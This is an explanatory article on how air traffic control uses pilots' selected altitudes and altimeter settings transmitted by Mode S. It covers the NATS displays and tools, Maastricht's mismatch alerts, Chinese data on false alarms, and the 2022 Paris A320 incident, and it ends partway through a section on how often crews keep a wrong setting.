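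Later work has tried to fill in what Rushby left out. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) uses separate models for the person's goals, the person's tasks, the interface, the device and its surroundings. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the exhaustive search with a simulation that represents the passage of time, which the small state machines do not. Wang and Pinto's 2023 survey considers such methods for airliners with a single pilot, where no colleague could question a blank space on the annunciator. Rushby had also suggested modelling a pilot and a controller together, since they may have different models of the same situation.

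## The pilot's selected altitude on London controllers' screens

Until December 2005, a London controller could hear a pilot repeat an altitude over the radio but could not see which altitude the pilot then set. That month NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, began showing the selected altitude on screens at London Terminal Control, which handles traffic to and from London's airports. NATS later reported a 63% fall in the risk from the errors the display was meant to catch. Some of that fall probably had other causes, but individual incidents and figures from another control centre suggest that the display helps controllers catch wrong selections. It helps much less when the pilot selects the right altitude but the aircraft doesn't follow it.

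### From the selector panel to the radar label

Air traffic control radar sends out a radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code and the aircraft's altitude. A newer system called Mode S (unrelated to autopilot modes) lets the radar address one aircraft at a time and ask it for particular data. The *Mode S Downlink Aircraft Parameters Implementation and Operations Guidance Document* (2025), from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes how these data reach the radar. The selector panel and other equipment send their values to the transponder, which stores them in more than 250 numbered registers of 56 bits each. The radar then requests the registers it needs.

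The selected altitude is in register 4,0, together with several related items.

| Item in register 4,0 | What it could tell a controller |
|---|---|
| Altitude set on the selector panel | The selected setting |
| Altitude from the flight management computer | A programmed level, such as a stop on the way down |
| Mode bits | Which vertical mode the autopilot is using |
| Target source bits | Which altitude the aircraft is steering towards, and so its active target |
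| Pressure setting | How the crew has adjusted the altimeter |

London controllers see the pilot's selected altitude in the label beside each aircraft. In *Mode S*, Edmunds (2010) shows the label for an aircraft passing 16,500 feet with 15,000 feet selected. The selected altitude is in dark orange to distinguish it from the actual one. Edmunds, a NATS policy expert who also worked as a controller, wrote the article for a safety magazine published by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation.

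The selected altitude reaches the controller's screen after a short delay. EUROCONTROL's *Preliminary System Safety Analysis for the Controller Access Parameter service* (2004) assumed that it would arrive within eight seconds 99.996% of the time. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses about 267 feet in eight seconds. The analysis also pointed out that a controller will notice if the value disappears from the label, but may not notice if it stops updating.

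NATS also built the selected altitude into a tool for holding stacks, where aircraft waiting to land circle one above another. Aircraft in a stack are hard to tell apart on an ordinary radar picture because they are almost in the same place when seen from above. The vertical stack list shows them in order of height, with each one's actual and selected levels. According to NATS's *Strategies for Level Bust Reduction in London Terminal Control*, the flight progress strips on which controllers record their clearances remain their primary source. Controllers can therefore check the selected level in the list against the clearance on the strip.

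Bezzina's *Another tool in the kit* illustrates the benefit with two similar stories. In both, a controller clears an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet and the pilot repeats the altitude correctly. In the first, the controller sees the aircraft pass 7,900 feet and asks about it, but the pilots have already received an instruction to manoeuvre from the collision-avoidance system. In the second, the controller looks at the stack list while the aircraft is still at 10,000 feet, sees that the pilot has selected 6,000, and asks the pilot to check it. The pilot stops the descent at 8,000.

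### Reading back one altitude and setting another

The usual protection against misunderstandings is the readback, in which the pilot repeats the clearance and the controller listens for any difference. The pilot usually does this before setting anything, so the readback can't reveal a mistake the pilot makes afterwards at the selector panel.

In NATS's figures for 2008, a correct readback followed by an incorrect action was by far the most common cause of level busts. Edmunds notes that this category describes what happened but not why. Flight Safety Foundation's *Altitude Deviations* suggests reasons a pilot may understand an altitude and still select another. The pilot may confuse the assigned altitude with another number in the message, such as a heading or flight number, or may have expected a different altitude. An interruption can also cause the error. The other pilot may then fail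 to catch it.

With the selected altitude on screen, the controller can make a second check after the pilot has acted, by comparing it with the cleared altitude. EUROCONTROL called this a "digital readback" in its safety analysis. In one incident Edmunds describes, a controller cleared an Airbus A319 to 13,000 feet, but the crew selected 11,000. The controller saw this on the screen and queried it, and the crew said it was a mistake. The aircraft kept its required distance from others.

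The display can also expose the controller's own mistakes. Another controller meant to clear one aircraft to climb to 17,000 feet, but mixed up two similar call signs and gave the instruction to a different aircraft of the same airline. That crew complied, so their readback would have matched the controller's words. The controller noticed the error when 17,000 appeared on the wrong aircraft's label. The setting matched the clearance he had spoken, but he knew which aircraft he had meant to climb.

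A third incident happened at London Area Control, which did not yet have the display. A controller cleared an aircraft to 37,000 feet, above another aircraft. The pilot read back 31,000 and the controller didn't notice the mistake. The first aircraft descended through 36,000 feet and the two came closer than the rules allow. The equipment at Terminal Control had recorded the selected altitude of 31,000 feet, which could have exposed the error, but the controller responsible for the aircraft couldn't see it.

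Under British procedure, controllers who see a wrong selection say "check selected level" and then the cleared level, without mentioning the value on the screen. Edmunds gives no reason for this rule, but the likely one is that a pilot who hears only part of the message could mistake the wrong altitude for a new clearance. The wording also makes the pilot look at the panel, which is useful because the value on the controller's screen may be out of date.

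Controllers must still check the pilot's readback, partly because the display is delayed while the pilot sets the altitude and the signal arrives. *Use of Selected Altitude by ATC*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, warns that a level bust sometimes follows within seconds of the mismatch appearing. A controller who corrects a wrong readback immediately may prevent the pilot from entering the wrong altitude.

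### How far to trust the 63%

NATS picked three causes of level busts that the display should be able to prevent:

- a correct readback followed by an incorrect action
- an incorrect readback by the right aircraft
- a readback by the wrong aircraft

It predicted a measurable benefit in 2006, compared with 2005. Edmunds reports that the risk exposure from these causes fell by 63%.

NATS calculated risk exposure by weighting each level bust by its severity, so the number of level busts may have fallen by much less than 63%, or even risen. In an invented example, a serious incident scores 100 points and a minor one scores 1. A year with two serious and 70 minor incidents would score 270. If the next year had no serious incidents but 100 minor ones, it would score 100, which is 63% lower, even though the number of incidents rose from 72 to 100.

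Weighting by severity is reasonable, since a deviation of 300 feet in empty airspace matters less than one that almost causes a collision. But a few serious incidents can then determine the result, and Edmunds gives neither the weights nor the number of incidents. NATS's *Using data to create predictive safety models* mentions the related difficulty that safer airspace leaves less data to learn from, so NATS also tracks smaller events, such as deviations of 300 to 400 feet in which the aircraft stay far enough apart horizontally.

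Changes in reporting also complicate the comparison. Reported level busts in NATS's UK airspace peaked in 2006, the display's first full year in London. Edmunds thinks this may reflect more open reporting as well as growing traffic. Before NATS introduced the display, Learmount reported in Flight International that the true number might be up to three times the reported one. More open reporting would probably add mostly minor incidents, because serious ones are harder to leave unreported. If so, it would not explain a fall in severity-weighted risk and might have hidden part of the improvement.

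The awareness campaign is a more serious problem for the 63% figure. NATS's Level Best campaign showed airlines radar recordings of real level busts and gave about 45 operators their own performance figures and league table positions. Pilots who had seen this material might have set altitudes more carefully, whether or not a controller was watching. Learmount reported that level busts in London's terminal airspace had already halved between 2002 and 2003, while the resulting losses of separation (the required distance between aircraft) fell by more than a third. NATS credited its awareness work for the improvement. Large year-to-year improvements were therefore possible without the display.

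Edmunds reports no comparison group, which could have helped to separate the two effects. NATS could have used the risk from causes that the display could not affect, or the risk in airspace where controllers did not yet have the display, such as London Area Control. If the risk in such a group had fallen by 30% over the same year, it would have been at 70% of its earlier level, compared with 37% for the three chosen causes. Dividing 0.37 by 0.70 gives about 0.53, so the display would account for a reduction of roughly 47%.

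Still, there are good reasons to credit the display with part of the fall. NATS chose the three causes because the display directly addressed them, and controllers received no other new support tools in those years. Traffic was also growing, which would normally increase the risk. Edmunds acknowledges that other factors undoubtedly had some influence. He also says controllers would not want to work without the display, though he calls this unscientific.

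Counting the level busts that controllers prevent would give many more events to analyse. In a ten-day trial in 2006, NATS recorded 1,454 actual or potential level busts that controllers had stopped, or about 145 a day. It normally recorded about one reported level bust a day, or around 400 a year. But in many of the 1,454 cases, the pilot had not stated the cleared level when first calling the controller. Most of those aircraft might have levelled off correctly anyway, so the trial doesn't show how many level busts the controllers prevented, or how often the display helped them.

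### Results from other control centres

Bezzina found that only two or three European providers had introduced the display by the time he wrote. All of them reported a significant decrease in level busts, in some cases about 25%. The 25% figure is much lower than 63%, but it covers all level busts, not only the preventable ones.

EUROCONTROL's safety analysis gives a rough way to compare the two figures. It put the share of level busts due to crew errors at 17% and the share due to confusion over the radio at 13%, and treated only these two groups as preventable by the display. Preventing 63% of them would reduce the total by

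0.63 × (17% + 13%) ≈ 19%

This is in the same range as the reported 25%, although NATS measured risk and the other providers apparently counted incidents.

More detailed numbers come from the Maastricht control centre, which EUROCONTROL runs for high-altitude traffic over the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. EUROCONTROL's *Maastricht Centre moves forward with implementation of Mode S enhanced surveillance* announced that controllers there could see the selected altitude and would get an automatic warning later that year. According to EUROCONTROL's *ATC tools preventing airborne conflict*, the display became available in July 2009 and the warning in December.

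The centre then reviewed 105 losses of separation since 2004 in which a level bust was the main factor. It judged that the warning would have changed the outcome in 35 of them, a third, which is close to the 30% in the safety analysis. The number of these 35 cases occurring each year fell sharply after the display arrived.

| Period | Selected altitude at Maastricht | Cases the warning could have changed | Cases a year |
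|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | Not shown | 29 | 5.8 |
| 2009 | Shown from July, automatic warning from December | 2 | 2 |
| 2010–2012 | Shown, with automatic warning | 4 | 1.3 |

If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a drop this large less than one time in a hundred. The single case in 2012 involved an aircraft that did not transmit its selected altitude. But Maastricht itself judged which cases the warning could have changed, and the presentation does not include yearly numbers for the other 70 losses of separation. A similar fall among those 70 would suggest that something other than the display was responsible.

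Whether level busts appear to be rising or falling can depend on who collects the reports. From 2010 to 2011, they fell by 15.2% in EUROCONTROL's incident data but rose in the data kept by IATA, the airlines' trade association. Definitions of a level bust also differ. Business Air News' *NATS aims to raise awareness of the dangers of level busts* gives NATS's limit as 300 feet, while EUROCONTROL uses 200 feet in airspace where aircraft fly closer together vertically.

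### Harmless mismatches

A selected altitude can differ from the clearance without being a mistake, because many departure and arrival routes have published altitude limits along the way. Under the ICAO rules that SKYbrary quotes for arrivals, these limits still apply after the controller clears the aircraft to a lower level, unless the controller explicitly cancels them.

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet on a route with a limit of 6,000 feet at one point. The pilot can comply in two ways. One is to select 15,000 feet and let the flight management computer stop the climb at 6,000. The other is to select 6,000 feet first and change it to 15,000 after the point. Both are correct, but the first puts the selected altitude above the current limit, and the second initially puts it below the cleared altitude.

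Mismatches also occur on final approach, when pilots may preset the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing, as the Asiana crew did at San Francisco. NATS removes the selected altitude from the label at that stage to avoid confusion. When pilots fly by hand, the aircraft may follow the clearance even though the panel shows a different altitude.

In its safety analysis, EUROCONTROL expected controllers to look mainly for values beyond the clearance, meaning too high in a climb or too low in a descent. Controllers who looked only for these values would ignore the second pilot's intermediate stop at 6,000 feet, which can't take the aircraft past its cleared level. But SKYbrary explains that when one crew accepts a clearance meant for another, two mismatches appear: one on the aircraft that wrongly changes its setting and one on the aircraft that should have changed it but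 didn't. These controllers would catch only the first.

### Letting the computer compare

In the original London system, the controller had to compare the selected altitude with the clearance herself. Edmunds admitted that nobody could guarantee she would always do this. The controllers' international federation wanted providers to settle what would happen legally if a controller used the information or failed to use it. Bezzina describes one provider that encouraged but did not require controllers to check the selected altitude. Making the check optional protects a busy controller from blame for overlooking a number, but it may make the check easier to skip.

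A computer can compare the selected altitude with the clearance if it has both. Bainbridge had objected that a computer that has the correct values may as well check them itself, but here the computer has the clearance only after the controller enters it. NATS was preparing to replace paper strips with electronic records, and Edmunds expected automatic warnings to follow. Errors or delays in the controller's entries would then be a new source of false alarms.

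At Maastricht, the selected altitude turns yellow as soon as it differs from the clearance in the computer. The clearance in the aircraft's label turns yellow only after a grace period, which gives the pilot time to set the new altitude. Since June 2012 the centre has also used the selected altitude in its short-term conflict alert, a program that predicts whether aircraft will come too close. If the selected altitude would lead to a worse conflict than the clearance, the program warns the controller of that conflict and ends the grace period at once. In one example, the alert came 11 seconds earlier than it would have without this change, before the aircraft had started to descend.

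Automatic comparison also reveals faults in the data that a person might never notice. Edmunds reported that a review of British incident reports since December 2005 found no case in which the controller's screen showed a different altitude from the one the pilot had set. But *Analysis of False SFL Mismatch Alarm in ATM Automation System* (2021), which China presented to an ICAO working group, reports that the system at Chengdu produced about 14 false mismatch alarms in the first week of December 2020. The alarms occurred because the system had received wrong data for register 4,0.

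According to the Chinese analysis, a radar may sometimes have received the reply to another radar's request. If one radar requests register 4,0 from an aircraft at almost the same moment as another requests register 5,0, which holds other flight data, the transponder answers only one of them. Both radars receive the reply, and because it does not identify the radar it was meant for, each processes it as the answer to its own request. More than seven radars covered some of the airspace around Chengdu, which made such coincidences more likely.

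The British and Chinese findings are compatible. Most of the wrong values at Chengdu came from one radar and lasted a single turn of its antenna. The Chengdu computer compared the numbers continuously and raised an alarm. A London controller who glanced at the label from time to time would rarely have seen such a value, and would have had little reason to file an incident report about it.

The paper proposes waiting until a second radar or a second turn of the antenna confirms the value. This would remove most of these false alarms but also delay the real ones. Leaving the system unchanged has a drawback too, because according to the paper, controllers become less vigilant and react more slowly when false alarms are frequent.

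Pilots have also complained about unnecessary queries. In *Downlink of pilot selected levels* (2019), the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) writes that when pilots select an intermediate altitude, a controller may receive an alert and call them to check, even though they have understood the clearance and are following it. IFALPA says these calls have led to confusion, frustration and even arguments on the radio, and regards them as a possible hazard in critical phases of flight. It still wants to keep the alerts because they are a valuable safety net, but insists that the selected altitude must not replace the pilot's readback.

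### When the aircraft doesn't follow the setting

A pilot can set the right altitude and still fly through it, as the captain of the MD-88 did, while the controller's screen shows the right number. The British review of incident reports found 35 cases in which the autopilot failed to capture the selected altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) wrote that the display had a very positive effect on level busts in NATS's airspace but was not the complete solution. *Level busts* (2014), a leaflet for controllers from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, warns that an aircraft will keep to its selected level only if all its systems work correctly.

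NATS has a separate aid for such cases, the Vertical Displacement Tool, which alerts the controller when an aircraft has passed through its selected level by 300 feet or more. The tool makes the same comparison as an altitude alerter in the cockpit, so it also misses wrong selections. But it alerts the controller rather than the pilots, which could have helped on the MD-88.

Some control centres also warn controllers when an aircraft's actual altitude differs from its cleared level. SKYbrary's *Cleared Level Adherence Monitoring (CLAM)* says these warnings are normally not triggered by differences of less than 200 feet or by aircraft still moving towards their cleared level. A level bust has normally occurred by the time the warning appears. The table applies these typical thresholds to the A319 and the MD-88, as if all three alerts had been active for both aircraft.

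| Alert | Values compared | A319 cleared to 13,000 feet, with 11,000 selected | MD-88 cleared to 5,000 feet, with 5,000 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch alert | Clearance and selected altitude | Soon after 11,000 appears | No alert |
| Adherence monitor | Clearance and actual altitude | At about 12,800 feet | At about 5,200 feet |
| NATS's displacement tool | Selected and actual altitude | No alert if the aircraft levels off at 11,000 | At about 5,300 feet |

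The displacement tool adds little if the controller already has an adherence monitor and has entered the clearance correctly, but it can work even if the clearance hasn't been entered.

None of the three alerts would show at the start of a climb or descent that the autopilot is in the wrong mode. ICAO's *The Problem of Low Efficiency of Vertical Intent Flag in DAPs* (2023), also presented by China, gives an example from December 2019. A controller cleared an aircraft at 8,400 metres to descend to 8,100. The pilot selected 8,100 metres but set a rate of climb instead of descent, and the aircraft climbed away from its new level. The mismatch alert did not warn the controller in advance because the selected altitude matched the clearance.

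Register 4,0 has space for information that might expose some of these problems. Its target source bits are supposed to indicate whether the aircraft will level off at the altitude set on the panel, at one from the flight management computer or at its present altitude. But during several years of monitoring in China, these bits and the mode bits were mostly set to zero. ICAO's technical manual recommends zero when the transponder cannot get reliable information, because the equipment on many aircraft does not supply it and a wrong value would be worse. Controllers therefore usually receive the selected altitude without the active target or the mode.

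The missing information matters more when a computer uses the selected altitude to predict an aircraft's path. Maastricht's conflict alert uses it to add warnings when the pilot has selected a dangerous level and to suppress unnecessary ones when the selected level is safe. A false extra warning takes some of the controller's attention. But if the program suppresses a warning because the aircraft should level off safely, and the autopilot then fails to capture the altitude, the controller has less time to resolve a real conflict. The Chinese paper recommends particular care when using selected altitudes in such safety systems, because the predicted path can differ greatly from the actual one.

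## The wrong altimeter setting at Paris in 2022

A controller who compares a selected altitude with a clearance assumes that the aircraft's altimeter is right. On 23 May 2022, an Airbus A320 approached Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport with the correct altitude selected but its altimeters set to the wrong air pressure. It came within 6 feet of the ground almost a nautical mile short of the runway, with 178 people on board, and neither the pilots nor the controllers realised how low it was. The aircraft was transmitting its pressure setting throughout, but the Paris computers did not process it. Controllers in London had a tool that compares this setting with the local pressure.

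### From pressure to height

An altimeter measures the air pressure outside the aircraft and converts it into a height. Pressure at sea level changes with the weather, so pilots have to enter the current local value, called the QNH, to make the altimeter read height above sea level. In Europe they enter it in hectopascals (hPa), which are the same as millibars. Near the ground, the pressure falls by 1 hPa for about every 27.4 feet of height, so

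altitude shown ≈ (pressure setting − outside pressure) × 27.4 feet

The QNH at Paris was 1001 hPa, but the crew had set 1011. When the outside pressure was 981.4 hPa, the aircraft was at (1001 − 981.4) × 27.4 ≈ 537 feet, while its altimeters showed (1011 − 981.4) × 27.4 ≈ 811 feet. The difference is 274 feet; BEA's *Serious incident to the AIRBUS A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), the final report of the French air accident investigators, gives it as about 280. A setting that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, because the aircraft is lower than its pilots think.

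On most approaches to large airports, a wrong altimeter setting does not change the descent path, because the aircraft follows a radio beam from the ground, part of the instrument landing system (ILS). That day the ILS for runway 27R was out of service while workers replaced its antennas, so the crew flew a satellite approach with barometric vertical guidance instead. On this type of approach, satellites guide the aircraft left and right, but its own altimeter determines whether it is on the descent path. The wrong setting lowered the whole path by 274 feet. A normal 3-degree path descends about 318 feet per nautical mile, so over flat ground the lowered path would reach the surface about 0.86 nautical miles too early.

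### Two approaches in the rain

At 11:32 UTC the approach controller cleared the crew to 6,000 feet and gave the QNH as 1011 instead of 1001. The co-pilot read it back. Two minutes later the controller cleared them to 5,000 feet and repeated the wrong value. She later told BEA that she might have mixed up the pressure with the flight's call sign, Red Nose 4311, and that 1011 is easier to say than 1001.

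She then gave 1011 to an easyJet crew, who read back 1001, and she did not notice the difference. The A320's crew could also have heard the correct value on the same frequency, because the controller gave it once in French, which the crew did not speak, and twice in English to other aircraft.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Altimeter reading, feet | True altitude, feet | Height above the ground, feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
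| 11:36:55 | The aircraft reaches the start of the final approach | 4,889 | 4,623 | – |
| 11:40:49 | It is 3.1 nautical miles from the runway | 1,395 | 1,123 | 837 |
| 11:41:32 | A ground proximity warning sounds in the tower | 919 | 645 | 239 |
| 11:41:41 | The tower controller begins to warn the crew | 811 | 537 | 122 |
| 11:41:47 | The captain pulls up | 735 | 461 | 52 |
| 11:41:50 | The aircraft reaches its lowest point | 679 | 405 | 6 |

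The crew had to abandon the landing if they could not see the runway or its lights when the altimeter showed 802 feet. With the correct setting, they would have been almost 400 feet above the ground at that point, but they were at little more than 100. They saw neither and went around. If the aircraft had kept descending at the same rate, it would have hit the ground about ten seconds after it passed 811 feet.

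The tower controller had forgotten to switch on the approach lights, which BEA lists as a contributing factor. It is uncertain whether the crew would have seen the lights had they been on. The nearest one was about 1,300 metres ahead when the crew reached their decision altitude. A weather observer put the visibility at 1,000 metres, while instruments at the runway measured more than 2,000.

As the aircraft climbed away, the tower controller gave the crew the correct QNH. The co-pilot again read back 1011, and the controller did not notice the error. The second approach was therefore just as low, but the rain had eased. The pilots saw the runway from more than 600 feet above the ground, corrected their path by eye and landed. The captain thought the flight had been uneventful apart from the go-around until his chief pilot called him two days later.

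### Checks that used the same wrong number

The co-pilot correctly repeated what the controller had said, so the readback could not expose the first error unless the controller noticed that she had misspoken. Both pilots told the BEA that they expected a controller to correct a wrong readback, so they took her silence as confirmation.

Before the descent, the crew had listened to the airport's recorded weather information and written down the correct QNH, 1001. The co-pilot said he liked to compare a controller's QNH with his notes but had no time to do so on this approach. Some airlines required this comparison, but the standard Airbus and Boeing procedures did not.

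The procedures required the pilots to compare the altimeters with each other. The A320 also raises an alert if the captain's and co-pilot's altimeters have different settings or show different altitudes. Neither check could reveal the error because both altimeters had the same wrong setting. The aircraft had no measurement of the local QNH to check that setting against.

Every nautical mile, the co-pilot also compared the altimeter with the altitude printed on the chart for that distance from the runway, and the numbers matched every time. They would have matched with almost any setting, because the autopilot was using the altimeter to keep the aircraft at the altitudes on the chart. The vertical deviation indicator stayed at zero for the same reason. EASA (2023), the European Union's aviation safety agency, has warned that these altitude and distance checks do not detect a wrong setting.

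### The radio altimeter and the silent terrain warning

The pilots had one measurement of height that did not depend on air pressure. A radio altimeter times how long a radio signal takes to bounce back from the ground, and its reading appears on each pilot's main display below 2,500 feet.

When the aircraft was 3.1 nautical miles from the runway, the radio altimeter measured 837 feet. With the correct pressure setting, it would have measured about 1,109 feet at the same indicated altitude. But the crew had no expected value to compare it with. Airbus told pilots to include the radio altimeter in their scan but gave no figures to check on this kind of approach. The reading also varies with the terrain, so an unusual value does not necessarily mean that the aircraft is at the wrong altitude. A draft EUROCONTROL safety study from 2010, which was never officially published, had proposed using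 the radio altimeter to detect wrong settings where the ground before the runway is flat.

A synthetic voice also calls out certain radio heights. Both pilots remembered the calls at 2,500 and 1,000 feet, but not the rapid "fifty, forty, thirty, twenty" near the ground. Tests on the aircraft's warning computers produced all the programmed calls. When qualified pilots replayed the incident in a simulator specifically to check the calls, they did not always notice or remember all of them either.

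The aircraft carried a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which compares the aircraft's position and height with a database of terrain and runways. Every landing aircraft gets close to the ground, so the "too low" alert switches off near a runway. This aircraft's TAWS used software from 1998 and took its position from the flight management computer, and its alert switched off 1.9 nautical miles from the runway. Before that point, the aircraft was too high to trigger it. Honeywell, which made the system, calculated that the pressure setting would have had to be wrong by 23 hPa, equivalent to about 650 feet of altitude, to set off the alert.

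Honeywell's 2003 software, using satellite positions, has a smaller area without alerts than the version on board and would probably have warned the crew at about 200 feet, 15 seconds before the aircraft's lowest point. In simulations by another manufacturer, ACSS, all versions of its software gave a warning more than 20 seconds before that point.

The BEA report estimates that about 1,600 Airbus and Boeing aircraft still had equipment that would give no alert in the same situation. Airlines did not have to update it. Even the latest standard for new equipment did not require an alert for an aircraft descending at the normal angle about 280 feet too low.

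### The tower's late warning

The warning in the control tower came from a minimum safe altitude warning system (MSAW). It takes the aircraft's altitude from the transponder, which always calculates it from a standard pressure of 1013 hPa. The system then corrects this altitude with the local pressure measured by the French weather service, Météo-France. The crew's setting of 1011 hPa therefore did not affect the calculation.

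The system predicts the aircraft's path 34 seconds ahead and checks whether it will pass less than 300 feet above terrain or obstacles. Normal landings meet this condition, so on final approach a filter suppresses the alert unless the aircraft is below a line sloping down at 2.85 degrees. During the last five nautical miles, the A320's lowered path ran almost along this line. The two slopes differ by 0.15 degrees, so the path and the line move apart by about 80 feet over that distance, less than the 100-foot steps in which the system processed altitudes.

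Small differences and rounding could therefore determine when the alert sounded. The aircraft flew almost the same path on both approaches, but the alert sounded at 239 feet above the ground on the first and at 842 feet on the second.

The first alert came only 18 seconds before the lowest point. The 34-second prediction was meant to leave time for the system to display the alert, the controller to speak, and the pilot and aircraft to respond. The controller began to speak nine seconds after the alert. He told the crew about it and asked whether they were okay and could see the runway, but he did not tell them to check their altitude, and the crew did not hear him. Several controllers at Charles de Gaulle told BEA that they were unfamiliar with the procedure for these alerts, most of which, in the approach room, concerned aircraft that the airport's controllers were not handling.

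DSNA, the French air traffic control provider, already had settings that would have warned the tower earlier. Its technical department had delivered them in 2017, but technical problems, a lack of resources and many false alerts during testing kept them out of service. In a simulation of the incident, they produced an alert about 30 seconds earlier, at 665 feet above the ground.

DSNA introduced a revised version in April 2023, then withdrew it and restored the old settings after many false alerts that summer. Pressure falls more slowly with height in hot air, so an altitude calculated from pressure is too low. On hot days with low pressure, this error and the rounding to 100 feet made aircraft appear much lower than they were. Charles de Gaulle was the only French site that rounded to 100 feet for this warning, while the others rounded to 25. DSNA began evaluating another version in October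 2023 and planned to introduce it in summer 2024.

### Matching numbers on the controllers' screens

Controllers at Charles de Gaulle could see the pilot's selected altitude. Before the second approach, the aircraft flew level for about seven minutes, cleared to 5,000 feet. Its label showed, in hundreds of feet, a selected altitude of 050 and an actual level of 050 or 051, so both appeared to match the clearance.

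The match was misleading because the Paris screens normally showed flight levels, which assume the standard pressure of 1013 hPa. The local pressure was 12 hPa lower, equivalent to about 330 feet, so an aircraft actually at 5,000 feet would have appeared as 053 or 054. The aircraft that was too low therefore looked right, even though one with a correctly set altimeter would have shown a small discrepancy.

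Controllers could hold down a button to display altitudes corrected for the local pressure. The A320 would then have appeared at 047, or 4,700 feet, but nobody pressed the button. The tower controller told BEA that using it took too long in practice. His assistant pointed out that during a descent they would also have to calculate the right altitude for the aircraft's distance from the runway.

Comparing the aircraft's transmitted pressure setting with the local QNH would have revealed the error without that calculation, but the system at Charles de Gaulle did not process the setting.

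### The British pressure advisory tool

NATS had introduced such a comparison more than 11 years earlier, after level busts in which a wrong pressure setting had played a part. Its *BAT Fact Sheet* (2010) gives 25 November 2010 as the start date for the Barometric Pressure Setting Advisory Tool (BAT). The first phase covered arrivals at Heathrow, Northolt, London City and Biggin Hill.

According to NATS, altimeter setting errors were then the second largest cause of reported level deviations in the airspace around London. NATS considered the risk significant when the forecast pressure was below 996 hPa. All pilots use the standard setting of 1013 hPa above a certain altitude and must change to the local QNH on the way down. A crew that forgets when the QNH is 996 hPa flies about 466 feet too low (17 hPa × 27.4 feet per hPa).

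The tool compares each arriving aircraft's transmitted setting with the current London QNH. According to SKYbrary's *Barometric Pressure Setting Advisory Tool (BAT)* (2024), it warns the approach controller when the two differ by more than 6 hPa. The table applies this rule to several possible errors at an airport where the true QNH is 1001.

| Error | Setting in the aircraft | Could the readback expose it? | Would the controller get a warning? |
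|---|---|---|---|
| The controller says 1011 and the pilot sets it | 1011 | Only if the controller notices her own mistake | Yes |
| The pilot mishears 1001 and reads back 1011 | 1011 | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot reads back 1001 but sets 1011 | 1011 | No | Yes |
| The pilot reads back 1001 but leaves the standard setting | 1013 | No | Yes |
| The pilot reads back 1001 but sets 1004 | 1004 | No | No, the difference is too small |
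| A faulty ground sensor reports 1011 and everyone uses it | 1011 | No | No, if the tool uses the same sensor |

The tool can catch an error that began with the controller because it compares the pilot's setting with the measured pressure, not with the value she gave over the radio. Displaying the pilot's setting alone might not have helped at Paris. The correct QNH was already on the controller's weather screen, yet she said 1011 three times. She told BEA that the sound of the number might have stuck in her mind. If so, seeing 1011 on an aircraft's label might not have surprised her.

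The flight data show that the A320 was already using 1011 when it reached the start of the final approach. A tool like the British one could therefore have warned a controller at least 4 minutes 55 seconds before the lowest point, compared with the 18 seconds left by the tower's warning. The controller would have had time to repeat the correct QNH and ask the crew to check it.

The comparison also depends on the aircraft sending its real setting. NATS found the data very reliable in most cases, but it excluded departing aircraft because some transmitted wrong values after climbing above the altitude where pilots change to the standard setting. For example, LVNL (2023), the Dutch air traffic control provider, reports that a design error on certain Airbus types causes the transponder to keep sending the old QNH after the pilot pulls a knob to select the standard pressure. EASA recommends that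 pilots of these aircraft turn the setting to 1013 by hand before pulling the knob.

### How large a difference should trigger a warning

A threshold has to allow for real changes in pressure, especially if a computer compares the setting with an earlier report. After the incident, a French working group considered this kind of alert in the cockpit. Crews normally enter the QNH in the flight management computer when preparing for the approach, and the aircraft could compare that value with the one they later set on the altimeters. In this incident, if the crew had entered the 1001 from their notes, the aircraft would have compared it with the 1011 set on the altimeters.

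To find out how much the QNH normally changes, Météo-France analysed almost 38.9 million airport weather reports from 2022. They came from about 3,700 airports worldwide, with more of them in the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. BEA gives the changes over 30 minutes.

| Largest change in QNH over 30 minutes | Share of cases | Share with a larger change | Altitude error from the largest change |
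|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hPa | 70.96% | 29.04% | 0 feet |
| 1 hPa | 99.77% | 0.23% | 27 feet |
| 2 hPa | 99.973% | 0.027% | 55 feet |
| 3 hPa | 99.989% | 0.011% | 82 feet |
| 4 hPa | 99.993% | 0.007% | 110 feet |

About 2,700 reports showed a change of 5 hPa or more, and only 8% of those changes were natural. That is roughly 216 cases, or one in 180,000. The others came from faulty sensors or people copying the pressure incorrectly into the report. These mistakes were particularly common around 10 and 20 hPa, so a cockpit alert might sometimes reveal a wrong weather report instead of a wrong altimeter setting. At Charles de Gaulle, the pressure passes automatically from Météo-France to the controllers' systems, which prevents copying errors but not sensor faults.

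These figures suggest that normal weather changes alone do not require a threshold as high as the British one. An aircraft's altimeter setting can be 6 hPa too high, which puts the aircraft about 164 feet too low, without triggering the London tool. If a cockpit check against half-hour-old data gave an alert for differences of more than 2 hPa, changes in the reported QNH would trigger it about once in 3,700 cases. The British tool uses the current QNH, so it needs even less allowance for old data. If the pressure suddenly drops by 7 hPa and the crew does not change the setting, the aircraft is too low and the warning is correct.

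A lower threshold would still have drawbacks. One London QNH serves several airports, where the local pressure may differ slightly. Controllers would also receive more warnings about small errors, often while talking to several crews. The Météo-France average also does not show that large natural changes in pressure cluster in storms, when pilots and controllers are busy.

Some aircraft have systems that can detect a wrong setting shared by all the altimeters. BEA names two, an altimeter setting monitor (ALTSM) and a corrected altitude monitor for use below the transition altitude (CAM-BTA). Neither was standard across the Airbus and Boeing fleets. To detect the error, an onboard monitor needs either a separate value for the local pressure or a height that doesn't come from air pressure, such as a satellite or radio measurement.

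### How often crews keep the wrong setting

A DSNA study compared aircraft altimeter settings with the QNH on the ground. According to IATA, the study found 7,328 discrepancies near the altitude where pilots change to the local setting. Of these, 2,312 remained at 1,000 feet and 2,269 at touchdown.

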